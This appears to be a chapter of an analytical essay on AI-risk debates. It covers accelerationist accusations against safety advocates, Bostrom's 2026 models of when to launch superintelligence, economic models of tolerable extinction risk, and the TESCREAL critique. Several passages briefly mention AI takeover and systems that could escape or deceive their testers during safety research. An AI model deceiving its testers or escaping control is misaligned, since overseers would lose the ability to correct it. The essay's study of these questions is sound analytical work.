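The *Notes* also criticize transhumanism, which itself favors technology. The two founders say that e/acc, "in contrast to transhumanism", has no particular loyalty to biological life, and they call an exclusive focus on transhumanism "awfully anthropocentric". They separately accuse their opponents of wanting to keep humanity in its current state. These criticisms apply to different people. A transhumanist who hopes to live for a thousand years and travel between the stars may be too anthropocentric for e/acc, but does not want humanity to stay as it is.

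### Thiel and Sacks

Thiel, who cofounded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes his accusation in religious terms. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes his 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, in which he said that people's default answer to existential risks is "one-world governance". He thinks the Antichrist, the deceiver who appears shortly before the end of the world in Christian prophecy, could take power by talking constantly about such risks and the need for regulation. According to The Nation (2025), Thiel told Douthat that the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg was a far more likely Antichrist than a mad scientist. Douthat objected that Thunberg was on a boat in the Mediterranean, protesting against Israel.

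Thiel developed the theory in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that this century's Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky, as Gizmodo noted in its headline.

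In 2026 Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican and published a second essay on the subject, written with Sam Wolfe, in the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that the Antichrist of this essay is a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics. The legionnaires serve him unknowingly. They sincerely want to prevent disasters, so they help build treaties and regulators that a tyrant could later take over. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel has reportedly applied the argument to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

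Sacks made a more ordinary complaint about Amodei's legislative plan of November 2026, which would require the leading AI developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it restricts.

### Claims about beliefs, motives and effects

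The critics often move between three claims without marking the change.

| Claim | Where it appears | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs: they dislike technology | Andreessen's manifesto, Thiel's lectures | People who fear AI also tend to oppose reactors, enhancement and growth | They support other technologies as much as anyone else does |
| Motives: they want money, power or importance | Andreessen's June essay, Sacks's reply | Their proposals would benefit them at their rivals' expense | They persist when their proposals cost them money or influence |
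| Effects: they stop progress, whatever they intend | The e/acc *Notes*, Thiel's 2026 essay | Rules against dangerous AI also hold back harmless technology | Such rules stay narrow |

Answering one claim often does not answer another. Even if Amodei proved that he loves medical research, Sacks could still be right about the plan. Some of the claims are also hard to reconcile. An executive who wants to monopolise AI hopes to sell a great deal of it, so he can hardly be a Luddite too.

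None of the three would show that AI is safe. At most, a claim about someone's beliefs or motives is a reason to give their testimony less weight.

### Whether people who fear AI dislike other technologies

A survey could test the claim about beliefs directly by asking the same people how likely AI is to cause human extinction and whether they support nuclear power, human enhancement or economic growth. If Andreessen is right, the people most worried about AI should support the other three least. Much of the early concern about AI came from users of the forum LessWrong, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, so these are obvious groups to ask. No published survey seems to report the two attitudes together, either for these groups or for the general public.

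Separate polls on AI and nuclear power don't show how many people both fear AI and support nuclear power. Suppose 60% of a country fears AI and 60% supports nuclear power. The share who do both could be anything from 20% to 60%. At 20%, two thirds of the people who fear AI do not support nuclear power, which is roughly what Andreessen would predict. At 60%, all of them support it.

Even a survey that asked both questions would need a sensible comparison group. If 80% of worried LessWrong users supported nuclear power, compared with 90% of unworried users and 60% of the public, a critic could cite the gap with the unworried users and a defender could cite the gap with the public. Only the comparison with the public bears on whether the worried users are hostile to technology by ordinary standards. A survey of volunteers could also overstate support, because people who know about the accusation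 have a reason to advertise their enthusiasm.

Without such a survey, the best evidence is the public record of particular people, which can refute a claim about everyone but cannot show how common an attitude is. Thiel's own list includes Yudkowsky, who originally set out to build superintelligence, and Bostrom, who wrote one of transhumanism's standard texts. In 2026 Bostrom published a paper that, on certain assumptions, mostly favours building superintelligence soon. Neither man fits the description "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

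Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The list includes both people who wrote the e/acc *Notes*, but also Kurzweil and von Neumann, who both worried about where technology might lead. Andreessen evidently doesn't think such worries disqualify a person from optimism. In his June essay, he himself agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

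Amodei is harder to classify. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about the dangers, including AI systems that escape control, deliberate misuse and the concentration of power. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, discusses both essays in *Full speed ahead!*. He praises Amodei for speaking openly about the risks, but calls the second essay a case for accelerationism and finds that position "abhorrent". He also objects that Amodei caricatures "doomers" as people whose language resembles religion or science fiction. Häggström wrote before Amodei asked for a slower pace in September. Within a year, critics attacked Amodei both for rushing ahead and for trying to hold others back, which makes it hard to sort people into friends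 and enemies of technology.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to control the speed of development, which is much less than a ban. People who build AI for a living are unlikely to dislike technology, and they count as enthusiasts by Andreessen's own test, which is to watch what AI builders do instead of listening to what they say. But the letter isn't evidence of the attitudes of people outside the industry.

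In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, gathered signatures for a declaration that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Steven Pinker, a psychologist known for books that celebrate human progress. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) uses the term "surprising validators" for people whose support carries weight because nobody expected it. The accelerationists who signed may not fit that description, because they have their own reasons to dislike Anthropic, which has campaigned for regulation. Their signatures may express annoyance with one company rather than fear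 of AI, so they are weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than they first appear.

### People for whom the description is accurate

Some people who fear AI do object to much of modern technology, or at least to the economy that produces it. Dave Rollo wrote *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026) for an organisation that campaigns for a steady-state economy, one that no longer grows. Unlike degrowth, this would not require the economy to shrink, but both movements reject growth as a goal.

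Rollo's argument begins much as Yudkowsky's might. Humans dominate the planet because they are more intelligent than other species, which they use as resources, treat as pests or push to the margins. A more intelligent machine could therefore take that position from humans. Rollo argues that companies are building such a machine anyway because the economic system pursues growth for its own sake, ties growth to "unrestrained technological advancement", and assumes that both are beneficial or at worst harmless. He says the prospect of trillions of dollars in returns encourages recklessness, and a small elite gambles with everyone's future without asking for consent.

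An enthusiast can accept nearly all of this account of the danger and still reject its explanation, which blames economic growth. Competition between companies and countries could produce a reckless race even in an economy with little growth. The nuclear arms race suggests this, since governments built warheads for reasons that had little to do with profit. The explanation matters because it determines the remedy. If growth is to blame, a treaty on superintelligence would leave the cause in place, and removing the cause would also restrict much that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both want. Andreessen attacks positions like Rollo's when he puts existential risk next to the limits of growth.

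PauseAI says most of its volunteers consider themselves techno-optimists, so some presumably do not. The group has no reason to turn them away, since people campaigning for one policy need to agree only on that policy.

Concern about AI also spread much further in 2026, to British and American legislators and to the Pope. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes many competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. As a movement grows, its typical member can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 80% of a movement's first 1,000 members are enthusiastic about technology, and that 9,000 more people join, 40% of whom are enthusiastic. Enthusiasts then make up 4,400 of the 10,000 members, or 44%. The charge of being against technology could therefore become more accurate about the movement as a whole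 each year, even if it remained false about the founders.

Technology enthusiasts and opponents of growth can support the same ban on superintelligence. Their differences would matter most after the ban passed, because they would probably disagree about lifting it. An enthusiast who joins a broad coalition therefore has a reason to insist from the start on written conditions for ending the ban.

### Who would gain from restricting AI

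The claim that fear of AI is a cover for self-interest is most plausible for large companies. Rules often have fixed costs, which small firms find harder to bear. A rule that requires $20 million of testing a year would cost a company that earns $100 million 20% of its revenue, but would cost one that earns $10 billion only 0.2%. The larger company might welcome the rule even if it didn't care about safety.

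Amodei's plan partly fits this pattern. Outside testing and resident evaluators cost money, and a wait that also binds Anthropic's rivals would hurt Anthropic less than stopping alone. But the plan concerns developers at the frontier, so a small company would escape most of it until it built something comparable. The plan's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models. One could test Sacks's charge by checking who has to comply with a bill, whether it exempts small developers, and whether its rules apply to products that compete with Anthropic's but pose little danger.

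Self-interest and sincerity can also coexist, as Andreessen recognises when he writes that bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". His analogy is therefore a good reason to read proposed laws carefully, but it gives us little reason to dismiss the danger. American banks may well have profited from Dodd-Frank, for example, even though the law was a response to a real financial crisis.

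Andreessen's attack on paid researchers is also weak because, although a salary might lead someone to exaggerate a risk, people who already believe in the risk are more likely to apply for the job. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what researchers believed before anyone paid them and what they still believe when better-paid work is available. A salary also cannot explain the views of PauseAI's volunteers. When Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links to a supposed example, he found a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

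People worried about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and the mistreatment of workers, have made nearly the opposite charge against the same researchers, accusing them of helping the industry. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems and attracted more than 30,000 signatures. Bristow and colleagues recount that it also drew criticism from researchers who thought it distracted attention from harms that AI companies were already causing. Some such critics argue that talk of extinction makes AI sound more powerful than it is and helps companies recruit. Bristow and colleagues note that people disagree about whether companies profit from such talk, but if they do, the warnings help to promote the technology.

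The accusers have interests as well. Andreessen invests in technology companies that regulation could make less profitable. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir benefits from light oversight of surveillance technology. Lichtenberg still regards Thiel's theology as serious, and the overlap does not make it insincere. Häggström suspects that Amodei is pressing ahead mostly for glory and ambition, and less for money. Nearly everyone in the dispute can find an unflattering explanation for the other side's position, so these explanations do little to settle it.

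### Stopping progress without meaning to

The claim about effects is the hardest to answer by professing a love of technology, because it could be true even if that love is sincere. In its broadest form, the claim is that a society can only be more or less permissive towards progress as a whole, so caution about AI would slow progress in everything else.

Andreessen makes the narrower prediction that restrictions will expand once somebody has the power to impose them. He writes that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", and cites social media as evidence. In his account, companies began by removing the worst material, and then officials and activists demanded the removal of more and more speech they disliked. He expects the same to happen with rules about what an AI may say. The example is relevant to rules about speech, where the boundary between harmful and merely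 unpopular material is a matter of opinion. A limit on the computing power a company may use to train an AI is easier to define and check, though officials could still lower it. Jacobs replies that rejecting every rule that could be abused would leave no laws at all.

Thiel fears the institution that would enforce the rules. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with authority over chips and data centres in every major country, and a future tyrant might find such an authority useful. This is a serious objection to a permanent global agency with wide powers, but a weak one to a waiting period of a few months under American law. Thiel's 2026 essay would be more helpful if it distinguished between the two. Lichtenberg complains that Thiel instead regards all regulators as instruments of the Antichrist, which makes it impossible to discuss the design of a regulator with him.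 According to Reason, Thiel also declined to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting the figure he fears.

A permanent world tyranny that ended all progress would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. So Thiel is also a technological enthusiast who warns of an existential risk, and he disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about which risk is greater. They could in principle compare the chance that superintelligence kills everyone with the chance that the effort to prevent it creates an inescapable world government, but calling either side Luddites doesn't help them do that.

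Andreessen's talk of murder refers to a more immediate harm of delay, the deaths of people waiting for cures. Patients can also die waiting when a regulator asks for another trial of a promising drug. Whether that delay was worth it depends both on how many patients died waiting and on how likely the drug was to kill the people who took it.

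## The view that transhumanist goals favour building superintelligence soon

Transhumanists have special reason to consider a more careful version of Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths. Someone who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing has to count each death from old age during a delay as possibly caused by the delay. Most people don't blame these deaths on the pace of AI research because they regard them as unavoidable.

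Whether building superintelligence soon is worth the risk depends largely on whose interests count. In 2003, Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026, he counted only people already alive and found that building superintelligence fairly soon could be worth a considerable risk of killing them all.

### Why delay costs little on the impersonal view

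Bostrom's 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", starts like an argument for haste. He takes an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might exist in the future as well as everyone alive today. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way has roughly ten trillion stars, and he supposes that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each. If those people lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

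Bostrom argues that even a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should not want humanity to develop technology as fast as it can, because extinction would lose far more than delay. Suppose that a flourishing civilisation would last a billion years and that each year would be equally valuable. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of the total value. Since extinction would lose all of it, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a hundredth of the total, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years.

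The size of the future population doesn't affect this comparison, because having a trillion times fewer people would shrink the loss from delay and the benefit of safety by the same factor. Only the length of the future matters, so the argument doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. Even if humanity had just a million good years ahead on Earth, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

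The argument does assume that waiting is safe. If war, engineered diseases and other hazards carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a century of waiting would add nearly ten percentage points of risk, which would far outweigh making AI one point safer. So even on the impersonal view, a transhumanist has a reason not to wait forever.

### When launching now is better than never launching

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million over a ten-year delay.

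His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If a constant share *m* of people die each year, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Never launching gives each person *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years on average. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone gives (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

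(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀,

which rearranges to

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom puts the average remaining life at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. He also considers a much smaller gain of 20 years, in case ageing proves hard to treat.

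| Remaining life after a successful launch | Quality of life afterwards | Launch now if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as today | 97% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years | Same as today | 33% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 67% |

The 33% figure is more informative than the 97% figure because it shows that the argument doesn't need anything close to immortality. If superintelligence gave everyone just 20 extra years, the argument would still make a 14% risk acceptable, which is the average estimate that PauseAI quotes from AI researchers.

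However, the comparison is with never building superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI would all accept building it eventually, under safer conditions, so to answer them an advocate of speed has to show that launching now is better than launching later.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds safety progress to the model. Until the launch, 2.5% of people die each year, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives each person a 50% chance of a very long life. After a year's wait, the risk is 45% and 97.5% of people are still alive, so the chance rises to about 54%. If the risk is only 5% today, the same wait lowers each person's chance from 95% to about 93%, because the added risk of dying during the wait is greater than the reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

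The best delay is the point at which these effects balance:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. At 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it started. Someone who accepts the researchers' average of 14% should therefore launch immediately, while someone who accepts the 30% average among AI safety specialists should wait about four and a half years. Even if the risk starts at 99%, the best delay is only about 16 years.

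Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but four years if it halves every year, because further waiting soon removes little risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that an immediate launch is best. This result is the least attractive feature of the model, because the people who most doubt that safety research is working may end up favouring the most reckless policy. If safety work makes no progress at all, the model favours an immediate launch even at a risk of 95%.

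Bostrom then changes the assumptions about value. With safety progress of 10% a year, his formulas give the following best delays in years. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Risk today | Basic model | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Later life twice as good | Extra years worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
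| 80% | 13.8 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 12.5 |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it greatly reduces the value of centuries far in the future but barely reduces the value of years people could lose soon. A better life after the launch shortens the delay, but with these discount and safety rates, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%. At higher risks, waiting improves people's chances of reaching that future.

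The last column accounts for risk aversion, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Drawing on research in health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years raises its value by only about two thirds. This assumption favours more caution, but none of the changes in the table produces a delay of many decades.

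The best delay also differs greatly between individuals. In the basic model, with safety progress of 10% a year, a person with eight years to live should favour an immediate launch if the risk is below 54%, but a person with 60 years to live should favour it only if the risk is below 13%. Bostrom infers that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward. He rejects the reply that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life. He suspects that extra years seem worthless at that age mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change.

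Other ways to extend life would weaken the case for building superintelligence soon. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, since most people could expect to live that long. Critics complain that he treats this as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Longevity research, cryonics and the enhancement of human intelligence are all established transhumanist projects, and success in any of them would make waiting for superintelligence less harmful. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, but notes that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

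### Moving fast and pausing late

Safety research may progress much faster once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers don't yet know how it will work. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally an indefinite period in which progress nearly stops.

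If this is right, a short pause at the end is worth more than a longer one now. Suppose that the risk falls from 20% to 10% in the three months after developers complete a system. About 0.6% of people die during those months, but the chance that someone alive at the start gets the benefits rises from 80% to nearly 90%. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, speeding up the earlier work is also worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner. He summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to such a pause than PauseAI's treaty is.

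Bostrom also models safety tests, assuming that a system with a 30% risk of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. Repeated tests therefore gradually distinguish terrible systems from tolerable ones. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to fix a date in advance. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

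The plan depends on researchers being able to study a nearly superintelligent system without losing control of it. If such a system could escape or deceive its testers, the most productive period for safety research would also be among the most dangerous, and the pause would come too late. Developers would also have to stop when they had the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on safety work, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are currently only a few months ahead.

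He does not regard the calculations as a policy proposal. They leave out the interests of future generations and assume that somebody controls the launch date. A real pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Computers and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.

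### Transhumanists who oppose slowing AI

Max More reached a similar position with a less mathematical argument. In 2004 he proposed the "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the precautionary principle, holding that the freedom to innovate is very valuable and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must count the benefits people would lose as well as the harms they would avoid. In 2023 he opposed a pause in AI development, and contrasted existential risk with what he called "existential opportunity". Everyone alive will die if nobody cures ageing, and advanced AI might help to find the cure.

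Ray Kurzweil also declined to sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. He thought its criterion, systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, was too vague, and he feared that those who agreed to stop would fall behind those who didn't. He also wanted to protect the benefits of AI in medicine and other fields, just as he had wanted to protect the benefits of nanotechnology when he argued with Bill Joy.

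More's principle does not by itself favour speed, because it requires people to count harms as well as benefits. Bostrom's model includes both, and still gives a delay of about nine years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. More and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that ageing is evil but disagree about a pause, simply because Yudkowsky thinks the danger is much greater. This case for speed also does not rely on successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, because its purpose is to keep living people alive.

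### Wealth, longer lives and tolerable risk

Many optimists hope that AI will make people rich as well as healthy. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) examined how much risk each benefit could justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so in this model people should start using the AI.

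As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (log utility), they should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption would be 55 times higher but the total risk would reach one in three. If welfare has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner. With a standard risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start in either case, because the expected loss would be 12%.

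Jones's second model has a single risk at the beginning and allows AI to reduce ordinary deaths. Its results give the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | Consumption grows 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small existential risk, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of more than one in four. Longer life doesn't lose its value as extra consumption does, because both the gain and the risk are measured in years of life. This is the clearest way in which transhumanist goals favour speed. An optimist who mainly wants economic growth should be quite cautious about superintelligence, while one who expects it to defeat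 ageing can justify a much larger risk.

This result can hold even when future generations count for more. If Jones gives the future more weight, the tolerable risk falls towards zero when AI only increases wealth, but it can rise above 90% when AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. However, this compares AI with never having it, and Jones points out that safety research might make it better to wait. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a programming error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best, so these results need careful checking.

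Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with much faster growth if AI takes over and shares human goals. If that faster growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45% under log utility. It falls to 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% at 2.

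These tiny numbers depend heavily on how well off people already are in the model. The results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would already have more than 99% of the welfare that any amount of wealth could give them, so AI could add almost nothing by making them richer. A year of life would be worth over 400 years of consumption, against about six in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner's welfare formula also leaves out longer individual lives, the benefit that matters most to Bostrom and More. Their paper is therefore a strong warning against risking extinction for the sake of growth, but it doesn't answer the argument about ageing.

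Growiec and Prettner also warn that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or chief executives who are much less afraid of the risk than most people. This matters a great deal because, in their model, a fairly small difference in risk aversion changes the tolerable risk from nearly 50% to less than 1%.

Caring only about living people can also justify expensive safety work. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an American. If AI posed that risk over two decades, spending 5% of national income a year to remove it could be worthwhile, provided the spending worked. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

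### Growth through a dangerous period

Another argument for speed is that faster progress could make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in an early draft that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", with technology powerful enough to destroy it but too little wealth to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first, but it would also make people rich enough to protect themselves sooner.

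The argument works best for what economists call state risk, which continues for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, by contrast, comes from inventing a new technology and ends once that technology is established (Goff, 2025). Suppose that nuclear weapons carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until better defences arrive. The total risk is about 9.5% if the defences take a century and about 4.9% if they take 50 years. Stopping technological progress is therefore not safe once dangerous technologies exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

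Superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that running a dangerous experiment sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But if rushing makes the experiments more dangerous, the total risk rises. For example, ten years of research at a yearly risk of 1% adds up to a total risk of about 10%. If researchers did the same work in five years at a yearly risk of 4%, the total would be nearly 20%.

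The newsletter fasterplease, in *AI acceleration*, presents the model as a reason to think that "going faster is often safer in the long run". That is a fair summary for technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) described an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. The model gives much weaker support for speeding up AI in particular. An optimist could accept their result and want faster progress in vaccines, energy and AI safety, but slower progress towards superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's early draft also includes a pessimistic case, in which eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable at any speed if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research becomes much less productive.

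### Consent, preferences and future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority. A supporter of speed might reply that nobody asked the dying to consent to a delay. But nobody chose to inflict old age on them, whereas a failed launch would kill billions through the action of a few.

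This objection should be particularly uncomfortable for transhumanists, who normally defend risky enhancements on the grounds that people may take risks with their own bodies. That defence does not cover risking the lives of people who would rather age naturally.

Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model maximises. He expects that most people would reject a 95% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they would also reject a 20% or 1% risk. He cites no survey, and people do accept dangerous treatment when they are ill. But he is right that the model leaves out much that people care about, such as the survival of their culture. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but only those who are already alive. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because old people would wait for their grandchildren's sake while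 young people would hurry for their grandparents' sake.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people at once so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average life would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would reject that bargain. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is likewise equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

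Critics also point out that Bostrom's models treat death as the worst outcome and assume that everyone benefits from success. If a few people controlled superintelligence, most of humanity might live under permanent oppression or never receive the treatments. Accounting for these possibilities would lower the acceptable risk by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad they are.

The most common complaint is that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations. If humanity dies out, more is lost than the remaining years of eight billion people, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. Häggström calls Bostrom's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets him publish reckless conclusions and then distance himself from them. He also faults Bostrom for studying the effects on existing people first, when there may be no time for a sequel.

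Bostrom has told critics that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one group in a "moral parliament", and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective and originally planned to include that perspective in this paper too, but left it out because the paper was already long. He also argues that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. His critics reply that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

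The best delay depends heavily on which view one takes, even with the same assumptions about AI. Suppose again that the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic person-affecting model, the best delay is about eight months. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths matter much less than the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity during the wait. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites, balances that background danger against the risk from superintelligence. If the background danger is 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is below 1%.

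Few people hold either view in its pure form, but even modest concern for later generations matters a lot. In Bostrom's model, if living people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

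## The view that transhumanism is itself a threat to humanity

Transhumanists disagree about how long to wait for superintelligence, but most want somebody to build it eventually. Some critics think this shared hope is the real danger, because people devoted to it might accept the end of the human species.

### The TESCREAL argument

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one bundle. The first four are transhumanism, Extropianism (an early transhumanist movement led by Max More), singularitarianism (the belief that superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon) and cosmism (a similar vision of merging with machines and spreading through space). The others are Rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is one of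 the most important moral aims).

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from the eugenics tradition of twentieth-century Britain and America. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres think the eugenicists' prejudices are still common among people who build AGI, and that the language of "safety" helps them avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety procedures for a system whose purpose they know.

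*AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) describes how the same movement could produce both the race to build superintelligence and the fear of it. Early transhumanists needed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI to become posthuman and settle the universe, but realised these technologies could also destroy humanity. They rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up the research and set out to make superintelligence safe enough to build. On this account, "doomers" and accelerationists disagree about the danger but share the same ultimate goal. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig) that the whole debate takes place within one worldview.

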